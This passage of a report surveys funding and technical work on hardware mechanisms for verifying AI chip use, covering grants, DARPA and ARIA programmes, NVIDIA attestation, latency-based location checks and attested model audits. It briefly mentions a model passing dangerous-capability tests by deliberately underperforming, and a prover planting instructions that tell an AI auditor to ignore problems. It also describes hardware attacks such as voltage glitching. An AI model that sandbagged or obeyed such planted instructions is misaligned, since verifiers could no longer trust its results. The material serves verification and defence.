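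Tallinn also paid for flexHEG work outside the round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists gifts chosen without applications by a group made up of Tallinn, two of the fund's advisers, and two to five anonymous voters. In 2024 the group gave $500,000 to the company Saturn Data for flexHEG prototypes and $200,000 for prototyping at Lightcone Infrastructure. A $100,000 grant to Jacob Lagerros for the same purpose appears twice, which could mean two grants or a clerical error.

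These gifts add $800,000 or $900,000 to the $4.1 million in recommendations, bringing the 2024 total for flexHEGs to between $4.9 million and $5 million and raising Tallinn's share to about 72 per cent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the committee's list as gifts and grants made, so this money is more certain to have been given than the recommended $4.1 million. The list doesn't show how much the recipients have spent.

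Adding up everything the field's members receive is a risky way to measure it. The same list shows that Mila got $4 million from Tallinn that year for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity, more than a hundred times what it was due to receive in the flexHEG round.

### Longview's broader call

Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million. It had five priorities:

- designs and prototypes of HEMs
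- tamper-resistant enclosures that fit existing hardware
- attacks on new and existing security mechanisms
- a dedicated organisation to build flexHEGs
- workshops and conferences

Applicants from any country could begin with a note of at most 300 words, and Longview offered to help promising applicants develop a plan or find collaborators. The call stayed open until 6 June 2025.

Longview wanted mechanisms deployable on leading NVIDIA chips within one to five years, because it thought AI would probably advance a great deal in the next few years and a slower solution might arrive too late. It therefore preferred firmware updates and add-on parts to anything that needed a new chip design. This preference also suits the likely applicants, because a small company can build an enclosure for an NVIDIA chip but cannot change the chip itself.

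Longview asked for a complete prototype for location checks that could place a chip to within roughly 100 to 500 kilometres. An early version existed, but it required trusting the server's main processor, which the operator controls. Longview also wanted devices that limit how fast data can leave a machine holding a model's weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy them. It suggested competitions in which some teams build these limiters and others try to defeat them.

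Longview would pay for surveys and position papers on hidden backdoors in chips but did not prioritise direct work on detecting them. This is reasonable for American export controls, but hidden flaws are a central problem for a treaty, and they led Cankaya to give up on mutually trusted chips.

The most expensive item was the dedicated flexHEG organisation, which Longview considered starting with $2 million to $10 million. The budget for the entire call was in the same range, so a large grant would have left little for anything else. Longview thought the organisation could produce working flexHEGs in two to three years, which is more believable than the 12 months in the 2024 call, even though that call also accepted single components. If an engineer with equipment costs $200,000 a year, the 2024 round's $4.1 million would pay for about 20 engineers for one year, spread across nine grants.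 That should be enough for laboratory prototypes of several parts, but probably not for a complete system that works in realistic conditions.

Longview Philanthropy may well have made awards, but the recipients and the amount each received are unknown. The $2-10 million is an estimate, so it does not belong in a total of money given. In a summary of its work in 2025, Longview said that it had helped to catalyse HEMs as a field. It reported directing more than $50 million across all its subjects but gave no separate figure for hardware.

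Longview sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets it support riskier or confidential projects. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page, one such fund supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers the full report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. It is also unclear whether this fund paid for any HEM work.

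### Money from 2025 and 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers a much larger round, with Tallinn as the only donor. It lists none of the engineering companies that received flexHEG recommendations or gifts in 2024, so it provides no evidence that Tallinn continued to support them. They may not have applied, or may have found other funding.

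Several policy groups that write about hardware verification received grant recommendations: $1,607,000 for MIRI, $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, $572,000 for IAPS and $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The $3.5 million total is all general support, and each group works on many other subjects, so the share that goes to hardware could be small.

Almost half of the $3.5 million was also conditional. The fund had introduced matching pledges, under which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. MIRI depended on this for $1,392,000 of its recommendation, or 87 per cent. Across the whole round, the recommendations came to $34.33 million:

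| State of the money when the fund announced the round | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid, through early advances called speculation grants | $6.15 million |
| Recommended or promised without a matching condition, not yet paid | $18.47 million |
| Payable only if other donors give | $9.71 million |

Less than a fifth of the headline figure had therefore reached anyone. (The fund had paid out another $0.59 million in advances that turned out larger than the final recommendations.)

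The fund's estimate for its next round was higher than its estimate for the 2025 round had been at the same stage. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing service, the fund estimated $14-28 million for its 2026 main round and expected to publish recommendations in the autumn.

A few other funders have invited hardware work as part of broader programmes. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which had a deadline of 25 January 2026, covers technical tools for governing compute. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on security technologies includes trusted execution, tamper-proof logging and hardware attestation. CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* programme pays outside technical teams, and its entry in TheShareWay, a directory of funders, lists hardware mechanisms for governing AI as a priority. It is unclear how much any of these funders has given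 to hardware verification, or how much the Future of Life Institute has given to it since its $1 million in 2024.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, matters most here because of its size. Ohio State's *Event Recap* of a funding event reports that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014. Its technical AI safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving* fellowship page. The entire flexHEG round was less than 3 per cent of that, so a modest change in Coefficient Giving's priorities could transform the field's budget.

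### Relying on a few donors

Private donors can act quickly. The 2024 call closed on 6 October, and the fund expected to make awards by the end of December. Longview aimed to decide within three months of a full application. Speculation grants are faster still, because the money arrives before the recommenders have finished. Speed matters because a treaty might need working verification within a few years, and a year-long funding decision would use up a good part of that time.

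These donors will also pay for work that is likely to fail. In 2024 nobody knew whether a flexHEG could be built, and no customer was waiting for one. Donors who accept that risk can still learn which parts are impractical, which is useful even if the device never reaches a data centre.

The drawback is that each recipient depends on very few donors. The 2024 round had three, but each group of recipients relied on one of them for most of its recommended money. If Tallinn had pulled out, the three companies would have lost 89 per cent of theirs. If the Future of Life Institute had pulled out, the American universities would have lost 94 per cent. These are worst cases, since the remaining donors might have filled some of the gap.

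There are also fewer independent sources of money than named funders, because some funders give to others. Open Philanthropy gave Longview nearly $16 million for general support in October 2024, and Tallinn gave Longview $700,000 the same year. The 2025 round included a recommendation that Tallinn give $175,000 to the Foresight Institute. None of these gifts was specifically for hardware, and the intermediaries' staff choose what to fund. But adding up every funder's reported giving would count some dollars twice, and a cut by one of the original donors could affect several programmes that look separate.

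People in a small circle can also make the same mistake. The 2024 round committed its money to one ambitious architecture before anyone had built it. The fund did ask for criticism of the design, and the S-Process lets a single dissenting recommender support an unpopular idea. Longview's call also spread the risk by including simpler mechanisms. But Tallinn chose the pool of recommenders in an earlier round, and recommenders chosen by a donor are likely to disagree less.

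The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its 2025 matching pledges are partly meant to bring in other donors and make recipients more independent. The pledges may do this for an established institute with its own supporters. A small hardware company would find them harder to use, because it would have to raise outside donations before it could count on the matching money for an engineer's salary.

For laboratory prototypes, the speed of philanthropic grants and their tolerance of failure seem to outweigh the dependence on donors. The sums are small, and if a donor leaves, the published designs remain. Depending on donors is riskier for a pilot, because someone must repair the equipment, fix the flaws that attackers find, and keep the staff who understand it. A developer would be wise to have a second source of money, ideally a public one such as Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency,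 before installing anything in a working data centre. Donors could also commit for longer. For a company like Amodo, $400,000 a year for three years might be more useful than the same $1.2 million for a single year, since experienced hardware engineers have little reason to leave a secure job for twelve months' work.

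## Drawing on government hardware-security programmes

Governments were funding secure computer hardware long before anyone proposed checking AI chips, and they have far more to spend than the field's private donors. Someone developing a verification device could save years by reusing the processors, design tools and test methods from this work. But most of this work is meant to protect a computer's owner from outsiders, while verification has to guard against cheating by the owner.

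### DARPA's secure processors

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme called System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH) in 2017, according to Security Today's *DARPA's First Bug Bounty Targets Hardware-based Security* (2020). Hackers often use software to exploit hardware weaknesses. Companies usually respond with a software patch, which works until someone finds another way to reach the same weakness. SSITH paid research teams to redesign processors so that whole classes of these attacks would fail.

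From July to October 2020, DARPA offered outsiders cash to attack the new SSITH processors. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 security researchers spent over 13,000 hours trying. Only ten attacks succeeded, and DARPA made and tested three fixes before the contest ended.

This is a good result for experimental hardware, but it is weak evidence about how well the processors would resist an attack by a state. The average researcher spent about 22 hours on the attack, while a government trying to defeat a treaty could give a team several years.

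The attackers also never touched the processors. CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes their access as virtual. But the owner of a data centre can open the server and attach equipment to the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack of this kind. The attacker replaces the chip's firmware, then disturbs the supply voltage at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check wrongly succeeds and the false firmware runs. It could then report that the chip was following the rules even if it wasn't.

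The contest's score may be less useful for verification than its evaluation platform and tools, which DARPA (2021) released as open source. A small company could adapt them to let many people look for software flaws in a prototype, but resistance to physical attacks would still need a separate test.

SSITH's cost is hard to estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* describes it as part of a multibillion-dollar electronics initiative, but that sum covers many other projects.

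### Design tools, tags and chip scans

Another DARPA programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon (AISS), tried to make security cheaper to add to chips. DARPA chose two teams to build tools that would insert defences into a chip design automatically and let the designer weigh their cost against the protection they give (DARPA, 2020). Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, was a prime contractor for the four-year programme (Synopsys, 2020). All About Circuits reported a plan to combine the new tools with commercial designs from Synopsys and Arm, so AISS had a route to ordinary products from the start. It is unclear how many chipmakers now use the results.

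Tools like these would help a chipmaker that had already agreed to add a security module of the kind CNAS proposed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new features to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The tools could shorten only the first period. A rival government would also have to trust them, because a program that inserts security circuits could insert a back door.

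DARPA's SHIELD programme, which began in 2014, aimed to combat counterfeit parts with a tag that a manufacturer could put inside a component's package. The tag was to be a tenth of a millimetre across and cost less than a cent. A buyer would scan it to confirm that the part was genuine. An inspector might use something similar to check that no one had swapped a declared chip for another, but the tag would not show what the chip computed.

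IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has worked on how to find out what is inside a finished chip, a problem more relevant to a treaty. Its RAVEN programme sought tools that could image every layer of a square centimetre of a 10-nanometre chip in less than 25 days. Petrie and Aarne want auditors to similarly image randomly selected chips and compare the scans with a published design.

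At RAVEN's target speed, scanning the main die of one H100, which covers about eight square centimetres, would take around 200 days, and the die's features are finer than those RAVEN aimed to scan. Scanning a security processor of a few square millimetres would take a day or two. This difference is a strong practical argument for putting the trusted functions on a separate small chip. Even then, a scan could miss the changes in chemical doping that worry Cankaya.

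### What the Morello proof covers

The British government's Digital Security by Design programme supported Arm in building Morello, a prototype processor with a security technology called CHERI. Researchers at Cambridge and at SRI International, an American research institute, developed CHERI with money from SSITH and other programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency.

An ordinary program finds data in memory by its address, which is a number. If the program has a flaw, an attacker may be able to change that number and make the program read or overwrite other data. CHERI replaces the address with a "capability", which also contains the limits of the memory the program may use. A hidden bit marks each capability as genuine, and the hardware clears that bit if anyone overwrites the capability with ordinary data. Programs can narrow a capability's limits but cannot widen them.

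Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of Cambridge's security researchers, describes a computer-checked proof that this protection works in Morello's design. According to the proof, no program can give itself access beyond what it could already reach, except by handing control to another part of the system through a few defined routes. The proof covers every possible program, which testing could never do.

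The main proof took two people about 24 person-months, and the preparation and testing took another 40. The researchers found three errors in Arm's specification that would have broken the guarantee, and Arm fixed them before making the chip. The total effort seems small for a component that nobody can repair after manufacture.

Proofs of this kind are particularly attractive to governments that distrust each other, because each could run the proof on its own computer instead of relying on the other's assurance that the design is sound. Running the proof takes less than four hours on a laptop processor.

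The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee has limits. It covers the instruction set (the definition of what each instruction does) but does not show that the physical chip follows that definition, which they considered beyond the state of the art to prove. The proof also excludes side channels, through which a chip leaks secrets by its timing or power use. It assumes that no external debugger is active and that the system software managing the memory is trustworthy.

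A company defending itself against hackers can accept these assumptions, because it controls its own debugging equipment and system software. When the company is the one being verified, it could use that control to evade the checks. CHERI would therefore do little for a verifier if the prover installed it only on the data centre's main processors. It would be more useful in a small monitoring processor whose software both sides had agreed on and whose debugging port they had sealed.

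### OpenTitan and other open security chips

The closest existing match for such a processor is OpenTitan, a project led by companies and a non-profit rather than a government. It is an open-source design for a root of trust, a small chip or circuit that checks a computer's software before the rest of the machine starts. Google and the Cambridge non-profit lowRISC were among its founders. Petrie and Aarne suggest it as a possible basis for a flexHEG's guarantee processor, which checks the AI chip's work against the rules. They also list Caliptra, a similar design for data-centre chips, and Tropic Square's TROPIC01.

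A treaty device needs an open design, since neither government would accept a processor that only the other had examined. Both governments can then look for flaws in the design and compare it with a scan of the finished chip. Hardware manufacturers, by contrast, often keep their security designs secret, hoping that this will make them harder to attack.

OpenTitan would need a lot more engineering. A root of trust mainly establishes which software started, while a guarantee processor must monitor an AI chip's work for months. Petrie and Aarne want theirs to match the speed of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, so it can repeat a sample of the calculations. They also want it to read the AI chip's memory, store months of records and control the encryption of traffic at 800 gigabits per second. They estimate that studying existing processors would take two to four person-years,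 and designing a suitable one another 10 to 40.

### When the owner is the suspect

Verification differs from ordinary security most obviously in physical access, but also in the owner's motives. A bank that finds a flaw in its servers wants to patch it quickly, whereas a prover that finds a flaw in the verifier's monitor has a reason to keep it secret and use it later. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring approval for updates from enough members of a previously agreed group, which stops the owner from installing a weaker version. This doesn't make the owner report flaws, so a verification programme must pay outsiders to search for them for as long as the device is in use.

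The gap is arguably smaller than it looks. Trusted execution environments already protect cloud customers from the company that owns the data centre. A covert adversary also has to avoid leaving marks, which rules out some attacks that would work in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne think software backed by these environments may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They doubt it would withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access.

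The transfer therefore works for components but not for whole systems. A proof about a processor's design remains true when the processor moves into a rival's data centre, but the result of a hacking contest does not carry over in the same way, because the attackers' access has changed. A developer who reuses a government-funded part should list the assumptions behind its security and replace each one that depends on an honest owner with another protection, such as an enclosure or a seal.

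### ARIA's flexHEG reports

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part study of flexHEGs, dated April 2025, that treats the owner as a possible attacker from the beginning. The study includes Petrie and Aarne's technical report. In the third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie discuss agreements between states, where they expect the technology to have its most distinctive advantages.

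The technical report ends with a plan for a $10 million to $100 million development effort by someone other than the chipmakers. The plan has four projects, and existing public work would help some of them much more than others.

| Project | Estimated person-years | Existing work to build on |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2–10 | Seals and cameras from nuclear inspections |
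| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | OpenTitan, CHERI, AISS design tools |
| Accurate record of what the chips computed | About 24 | Little in the programmes above |
| Automatic checks of that record against the rules | 14 or more | Little in the programmes above |

The estimates add up to between 52 and 92 person-years, plus the work of combining the parts. At roughly $200,000 per engineer per year, the labour would cost $10 million to $18 million, which leaves much of the proposed budget for chips, manufacturing and installation. About 38 person-years would go on the last two projects, for which a developer could reuse very little existing work. Determining whether a cluster trained a forbidden model is a new problem, because hardware-security agencies have had no reason to do it.

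Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the rest of the decade. They estimated that a successful project could reach deployment in two to four years if the parts fitted existing hardware easily. By that estimate, a full effort begun now would finish between late 2028 and late 2030, after many of those data centres had opened.

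### How much of Scaling Trust is about chips?

ARIA's newer £49.8 million programme, Scaling Trust, may be a less natural source of money for this work than it first appears. ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million. The programme is about AI agents that act for different people or organisations and need to make deals without trusting each other. For instance, two agents might negotiate a purchase while keeping their owners' limits secret.

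The programme has three tracks. One is the Arena, a series of competitions in which agents try to complete tasks without breaking their security rules while others try to make them fail. Another funds open-source tools for the agents. The third is fundamental research, which includes most of the hardware work in a part called Cyber-Physical Primitives, on confirming that a sensor reading, a manufacturing process or a biological sample is authentic. The call lists trusted hardware, such as tamper-resistant sensors, as one of three topics in that part.

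ARIA planned to fund one research centre in this area, at £2 million to £3 million. If the centre worked only on trusted hardware, it would use about 6 per cent of the programme's budget. Each smaller research grant, worth £100,000 to £300,000, could add at most 0.6 per cent. None of the money is reserved for checking AI chips, so the share directly relevant to verification may be close to zero.

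ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust*, lists commitment devices among the things ARIA does not expect to fund. These bind a party to a future course of action, as a flexHEG would bind a state. The thesis also describes secure hardware as practical today but weaker than cryptography, and suggests using it now where the stakes are low. The stakes of a treaty on frontier AI would be high. Before the main programme, ARIA funded 14 short research projects, which are listed on the *Scaling Trust* discovery page. They include work on supply-chain records, molecular memory and robots, and no project title mentions AI chips.

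A verification developer could still win ARIA funding. The power sensors that Baker and colleagues want in data centres must resist tampering by the building's owner, which is very close to the call's own example. ARIA's usual requirement that software be released under permissive open-source licences also suits a device that rivals must inspect. The call closed in March 2026, but Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust* gives a first cut-off of 31 October for a new rolling call, with further rounds every three months. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects through the rolling call.

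ARIA has two other funding routes. In the summer of 2026 it invited proposals for about ten exploratory projects on trust in the physical world, each worth up to £500,000, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*. ARIA is also looking for teams to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, through the £59 million programme described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. A central red team will then attack the software. The software on a guarantee processor might qualify, and the proofs would be more useful for a treaty than most of what Scaling Trust is funding.

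The programme also helps the field indirectly, by giving Amodo work that makes it less dependent on Jaan Tallinn and lets it keep hardware engineers between verification projects. Amodo, the largest intended recipient in the 2024 flexHEG round, is one of three companies building the Arena, a testing ground for AI agents, with ARIA. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* funding page gives early 2027 as the expected opening date. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Scaling Trust Arena* lists the contract as worth up to £10 million over up to three years, though Amodo's share is unclear. Amodo also provides engineering help to 32 other teams that ARIA funds (ARIA, 2026). Its engineers are not developing verification hardware while they build the Arena, so the contract should not be counted as spending on HEMs.

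### Public budgets in 2026

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (June 2026) promises more than £1.1 billion of public and private investment, including a new £18 million research programme on hardware security, with memory protection as a priority and CHERI as a leading British technology. The programme is several times the size of the whole 2024 flexHEG round. The government aims to help companies turn research into products that protect their customers, and none of the measures in the plan's summary is for verifying how people use AI chips.

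The plan's purchasing budget may be more useful for verification than its research budget. The government intends to spend £750 million on a supercomputer for researchers, including £400 million on specialised AI chips, and it wants to use its purchases to set expectations about security. As the buyer, it could ask for a small section of the machine to have sealed trays or places to attach network taps. This would add little to the cost and would let a pilot run on a machine with real workloads, which is hard for a small company to get access to.

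Britain is also expanding ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, where companies test new AI hardware on realistic workloads. ARIA had already put £50 million into this area, and the plan adds at least £20 million. If ARIA agreed to admit a monitoring device, its developer could use the lab to measure how much the device slows down a system, which data-centre operators will want to know before they install one.

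It is unclear how much the British and American AI institutes, or the US commerce and energy departments, spend on verification hardware. The Commerce Department's 2023 request for ideas about chip features offered the prospect of export exemptions rather than research funding. The Energy Department's arms-control laboratories have relevant expertise, but their nuclear budgets do not show how much work they do on AI. In Europe, a government-funded institute is due to host Lucid Computing's testbed. It is also unclear how much, if anything, China spends on similar work. Chinese spending may matter most, because China would be more likely to trust a device that its own engineers had helped to develop.

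In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Verification hardware is an obvious candidate for such an effort, but it is unclear whether the letter led to any funding. It appeared about two months before the US budget year began on 1 October, which left little time to create a new programme in the ordinary budget. An agency that wanted to respond quickly would probably have had to redirect existing funds.

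## Demonstrating governance functions on chips already in use

Developers can test some governance functions without making any hardware. Since 2023, NVIDIA has sold graphics processing units (GPUs), its main type of AI chip, that can attest to their own identity and firmware. Cloud customers use this feature to check that a rented GPU is genuine before sending it secrets. Researchers and companies have used it, or similar features on ordinary processors, to build location checks and private tests of AI models. Most of these demonstrations are small, and most assume the operator has not opened the server.

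### From a key in the chip to a released model

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how its GPUs attest. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details on an H100 by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. Together with the final release of data, the procedure has five steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, which only a security processor inside the chip can read. NVIDIA signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine GPU.
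2. The chip starts from code that nobody can change. It checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, and records a hash of the firmware, called a measurement. It then combines its secret with some of these measurements to make a second key for signing reports.
3. A checking program asks for a report. The chip returns 64 records of measurements and the versions of its firmware and driver, all signed with the second key.
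4. The program follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has been revoked. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that firmware and driver and compares them with the report. One mismatch is enough for the chip to fail.
5. If everything matches, the owner of the data or model releases it to the machine.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a way to automate the last step. The server receives an encrypted disk, and a separate service called a key broker holds the key. If someone has altered the server's firmware or operating system, its measurements don't match the expected ones, so the broker withholds the key and the disk stays unreadable.

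The checking program in steps three and four usually runs on the same server as the GPU, inside a virtual machine that the main processor protects, so an outsider must check the processor too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a combined check in which an Intel processor and the GPUs each supply a signed report. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

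The release step is much less useful in a treaty. A cloud customer who gets a bad report can refuse to send the model, but a prover already has its own model and can run it without permission. The verifier can withhold only what it owns, such as a set of secret test questions. Otherwise a failed report is only evidence, and someone has to decide how to respond.

### What a valid report leaves open

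If the hardware is sound, a valid GPU report proves that a genuine chip is running approved firmware with its protections switched on. The processor's report adds which software the protected virtual machine started with. Most of what a treaty verifier wants to know is missing:

- **Location.** *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that vendors' attestation gives no information about where a machine is.
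- **Total computing power used.** A report describes one chip at one moment. It doesn't count the chip's operations over a month.
- **Purpose.** The same training program can adapt a model for medicine or for weapons research, and the measurements would be identical.

The verifier also has to know which program a measurement, or hash, represents, which requires having seen the program or trusting someone who has. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the operator of secret code can prove that it ran correctly, but cannot prove through attestation alone that the code has a particular property, such as being safe.

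The protection also has weaknesses. Gu and colleagues found that some messages between an H100 and the server's processor travel with unencrypted labels, so whoever controls the server can see when certain management commands run and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop them. They also scanned about 4.2 million positions in the chip's control registers and found that 1,042 still returned values in protected mode. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these do. The researchers reported their findings to the company.

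NVIDIA makes the key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. This is a difficulty for a treaty, because a Chinese inspector would be relying on an American company for all four.

### The arithmetic of a location check

Location checks add timing to attestation. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to return it signed. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres from the landmark.

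Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Singapore, where there is also a landmark. China's Hainan island is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least about 13 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 5 milliseconds is within 750 kilometres of the landmark, so it cannot be on Hainan. A chip that takes 20 milliseconds could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres, but it hasn't necessarily been smuggled, since a busy network would cause the same delay. The verifier can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply, because congestion can only add time.

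Light in optical fibre moves at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables rarely run straight, so the true distance is usually well below the limit. Basing the limit on the vacuum speed is safer, even though the fibre speed would give a tighter circle, because a smuggler could send part of the signal by radio, which travels at nearly the vacuum speed.

The check works less well near a border. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 150 kilometres to its estimated maximum distance from the landmark. A slow signature could therefore make the test useless across the strait while hardly affecting the Singapore test.

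*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s. Lucid Computing, the startup planning a pilot in Europe that will be tested with attacks, also develops location checks, but it is unclear how accurate its product is or what attacks it has survived.

### NVIDIA's own tracking software

The largest deployment is NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, which began in 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring the health of GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

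The operator installs a small program (the agent) on each server. NVIDIA has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. Daily or on demand, the agent sends NVIDIA a signed report from the GPU, and NVIDIA compares it with the reference values and returns a pass or a fail. The service attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can monitor older chips such as the H100 but does not attest them, even though an H100 can produce a report.

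The service estimates a GPU's location from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that this is roughly as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address. That is usually enough to identify the country, which is what an export official most wants to know, but it may not be enough near a border.

Fleet Intelligence is in production as a maintenance tool, but it is unclear whether anyone independent has tried to defeat it as a location check. The operator controls the server the agent runs on, and a smuggler wouldn't install the agent. But if NVIDIA knows which chips it sold to a provider, it can notice when one of them stops reporting, giving investigators a lead.

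CSET recommends instead that a third party, certified by the US export bureau, run the landmarks and the reporting servers, because a company that sells the chips has a conflict of interest. It would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. The regulator would let companies try different methods first and choose among them after a test period.

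### Attested tests of private models

Other demonstrations aim to verify which model is running and whether it has passed its tests. Developers don't want to give auditors their models, and auditors don't want to share their test questions because developers could train the models on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the model and the questions inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

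The trusted execution environment (TEE) starts from a public software image, makes a fresh encryption key and attests to both the image and the key. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the model and the test, both encrypted. The TEE runs the test and releases a single score, with a signed statement that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Anyone can look up the statement in a public log.

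After the test, the developer can offer the model to users from a TEE, which runs a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The TEE also signs each answer, so a user can prove which model gave it. This is close to the claim in Amodo's example, that the model on a set of chips is one that has passed agreed evaluations. But the design covers only the machines that take part, and a model could still have passed by deliberately underperforming on a test for dangerous skills.

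Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which protect work on ordinary processors, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model, a version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, to make it fit. They compared it with the same model, uncompressed, on an unprotected GPU:

| Measure | Protected processor | Unprotected GPU |
|---|---|---|
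| Accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Speed, in tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares an unprotected CPU with the GPU. The protected version would take 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Most of the overhead comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times.

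The other obstacle was model size, because in 2025 the protected mode that Schnabl and colleagues considered could not spread a model over several GPUs. Blackwell chips now encrypt the links between GPUs, so a test of a much larger model looks feasible. Schnabl and colleagues also cite earlier work that used TEEs to evaluate models, by the privacy software developer OpenMined, but they consider it less general and harder to reproduce than their own.

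Trust in the hardware vendor remains a problem. The parties could run the same test on several vendors' TEEs, and each could rely on the result from the one it trusts. But every TEE would then hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any of them could leak both, so each extra vendor helps the verifier but adds to the prover's risk.

### Questions about code that nobody may read

A score is easy to compute, but a verifier may also want to answer less precise questions, such as whether a developer's training code includes an agreed safety check. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses an AI model to answer such questions. Rowstron works at ARIA, the British agency behind the flexHEG study.

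The verifier sends questions to an AI auditor inside a TEE. The auditor reads the prover's files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore carries at most two bits, and a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits, which is far too little to steal a model. But four sessions could in principle leak a 256-bit encryption key, so the prover would also have to limit the number of sessions.

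Before the session starts, the prover commits to a hash of every file, which stops it from swapping files partway through. Both sides then sign a running hash of everything the auditor requests and receives.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. For each paper, the system judged whether the code did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that the paper's results came from it. Of the 42 answers, 37 were yes, as expected, and the other five looked correct on inspection. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, all 42 answers became no. Auditing one codebase took between 20 and 85 minutes.

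The system also caught a mistake in Rowstron's work. An early draft of the paper described the limit on questions before Rowstron had added it to the code, and the auditor reported it missing.

Answers were less stable on the more subjective questions of whether the code was complete, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Changing the paper should have made little difference to these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed. A treaty could not rely on such a borderline answer unless the parties had agreed on what to do when a second run gave a different one.

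The prototype doesn't yet show that the security works. Rowstron's computer had no suitable TEE, so the experiment emulated both the TEE and its attestation. The auditor also sent what it read to a Google model over the internet, so Google could see the code even though the verifier couldn't. A rival government would presumably insist on a model running inside the TEE, and Rowstron expects protected GPUs to make that possible for the best models.

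A prover could also hide instructions in its files telling the auditor to ignore problems. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot fully prevent this, and relies on the signed record to expose them later. That may deter a company, because a court could order it to hand over the record. A state is harder to compel, and the detailed log is encrypted so that only the prover can read it. For a treaty, the parties would need to give someone else a copy of the key, or agree on when the prover must open the log.

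### Which accelerators have the feature

Governance functions on existing chips depend on what chipmakers choose to include. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 surveyed the accelerators that American frontier developers used as of early 2026 and found that only NVIDIA's appeared to have confidential computing built into the chip.

| Developer | Confidential computing on its AI accelerators |
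|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Built in since the H100. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs can join a protected virtual machine over an encrypted link, but have no TEE of their own |
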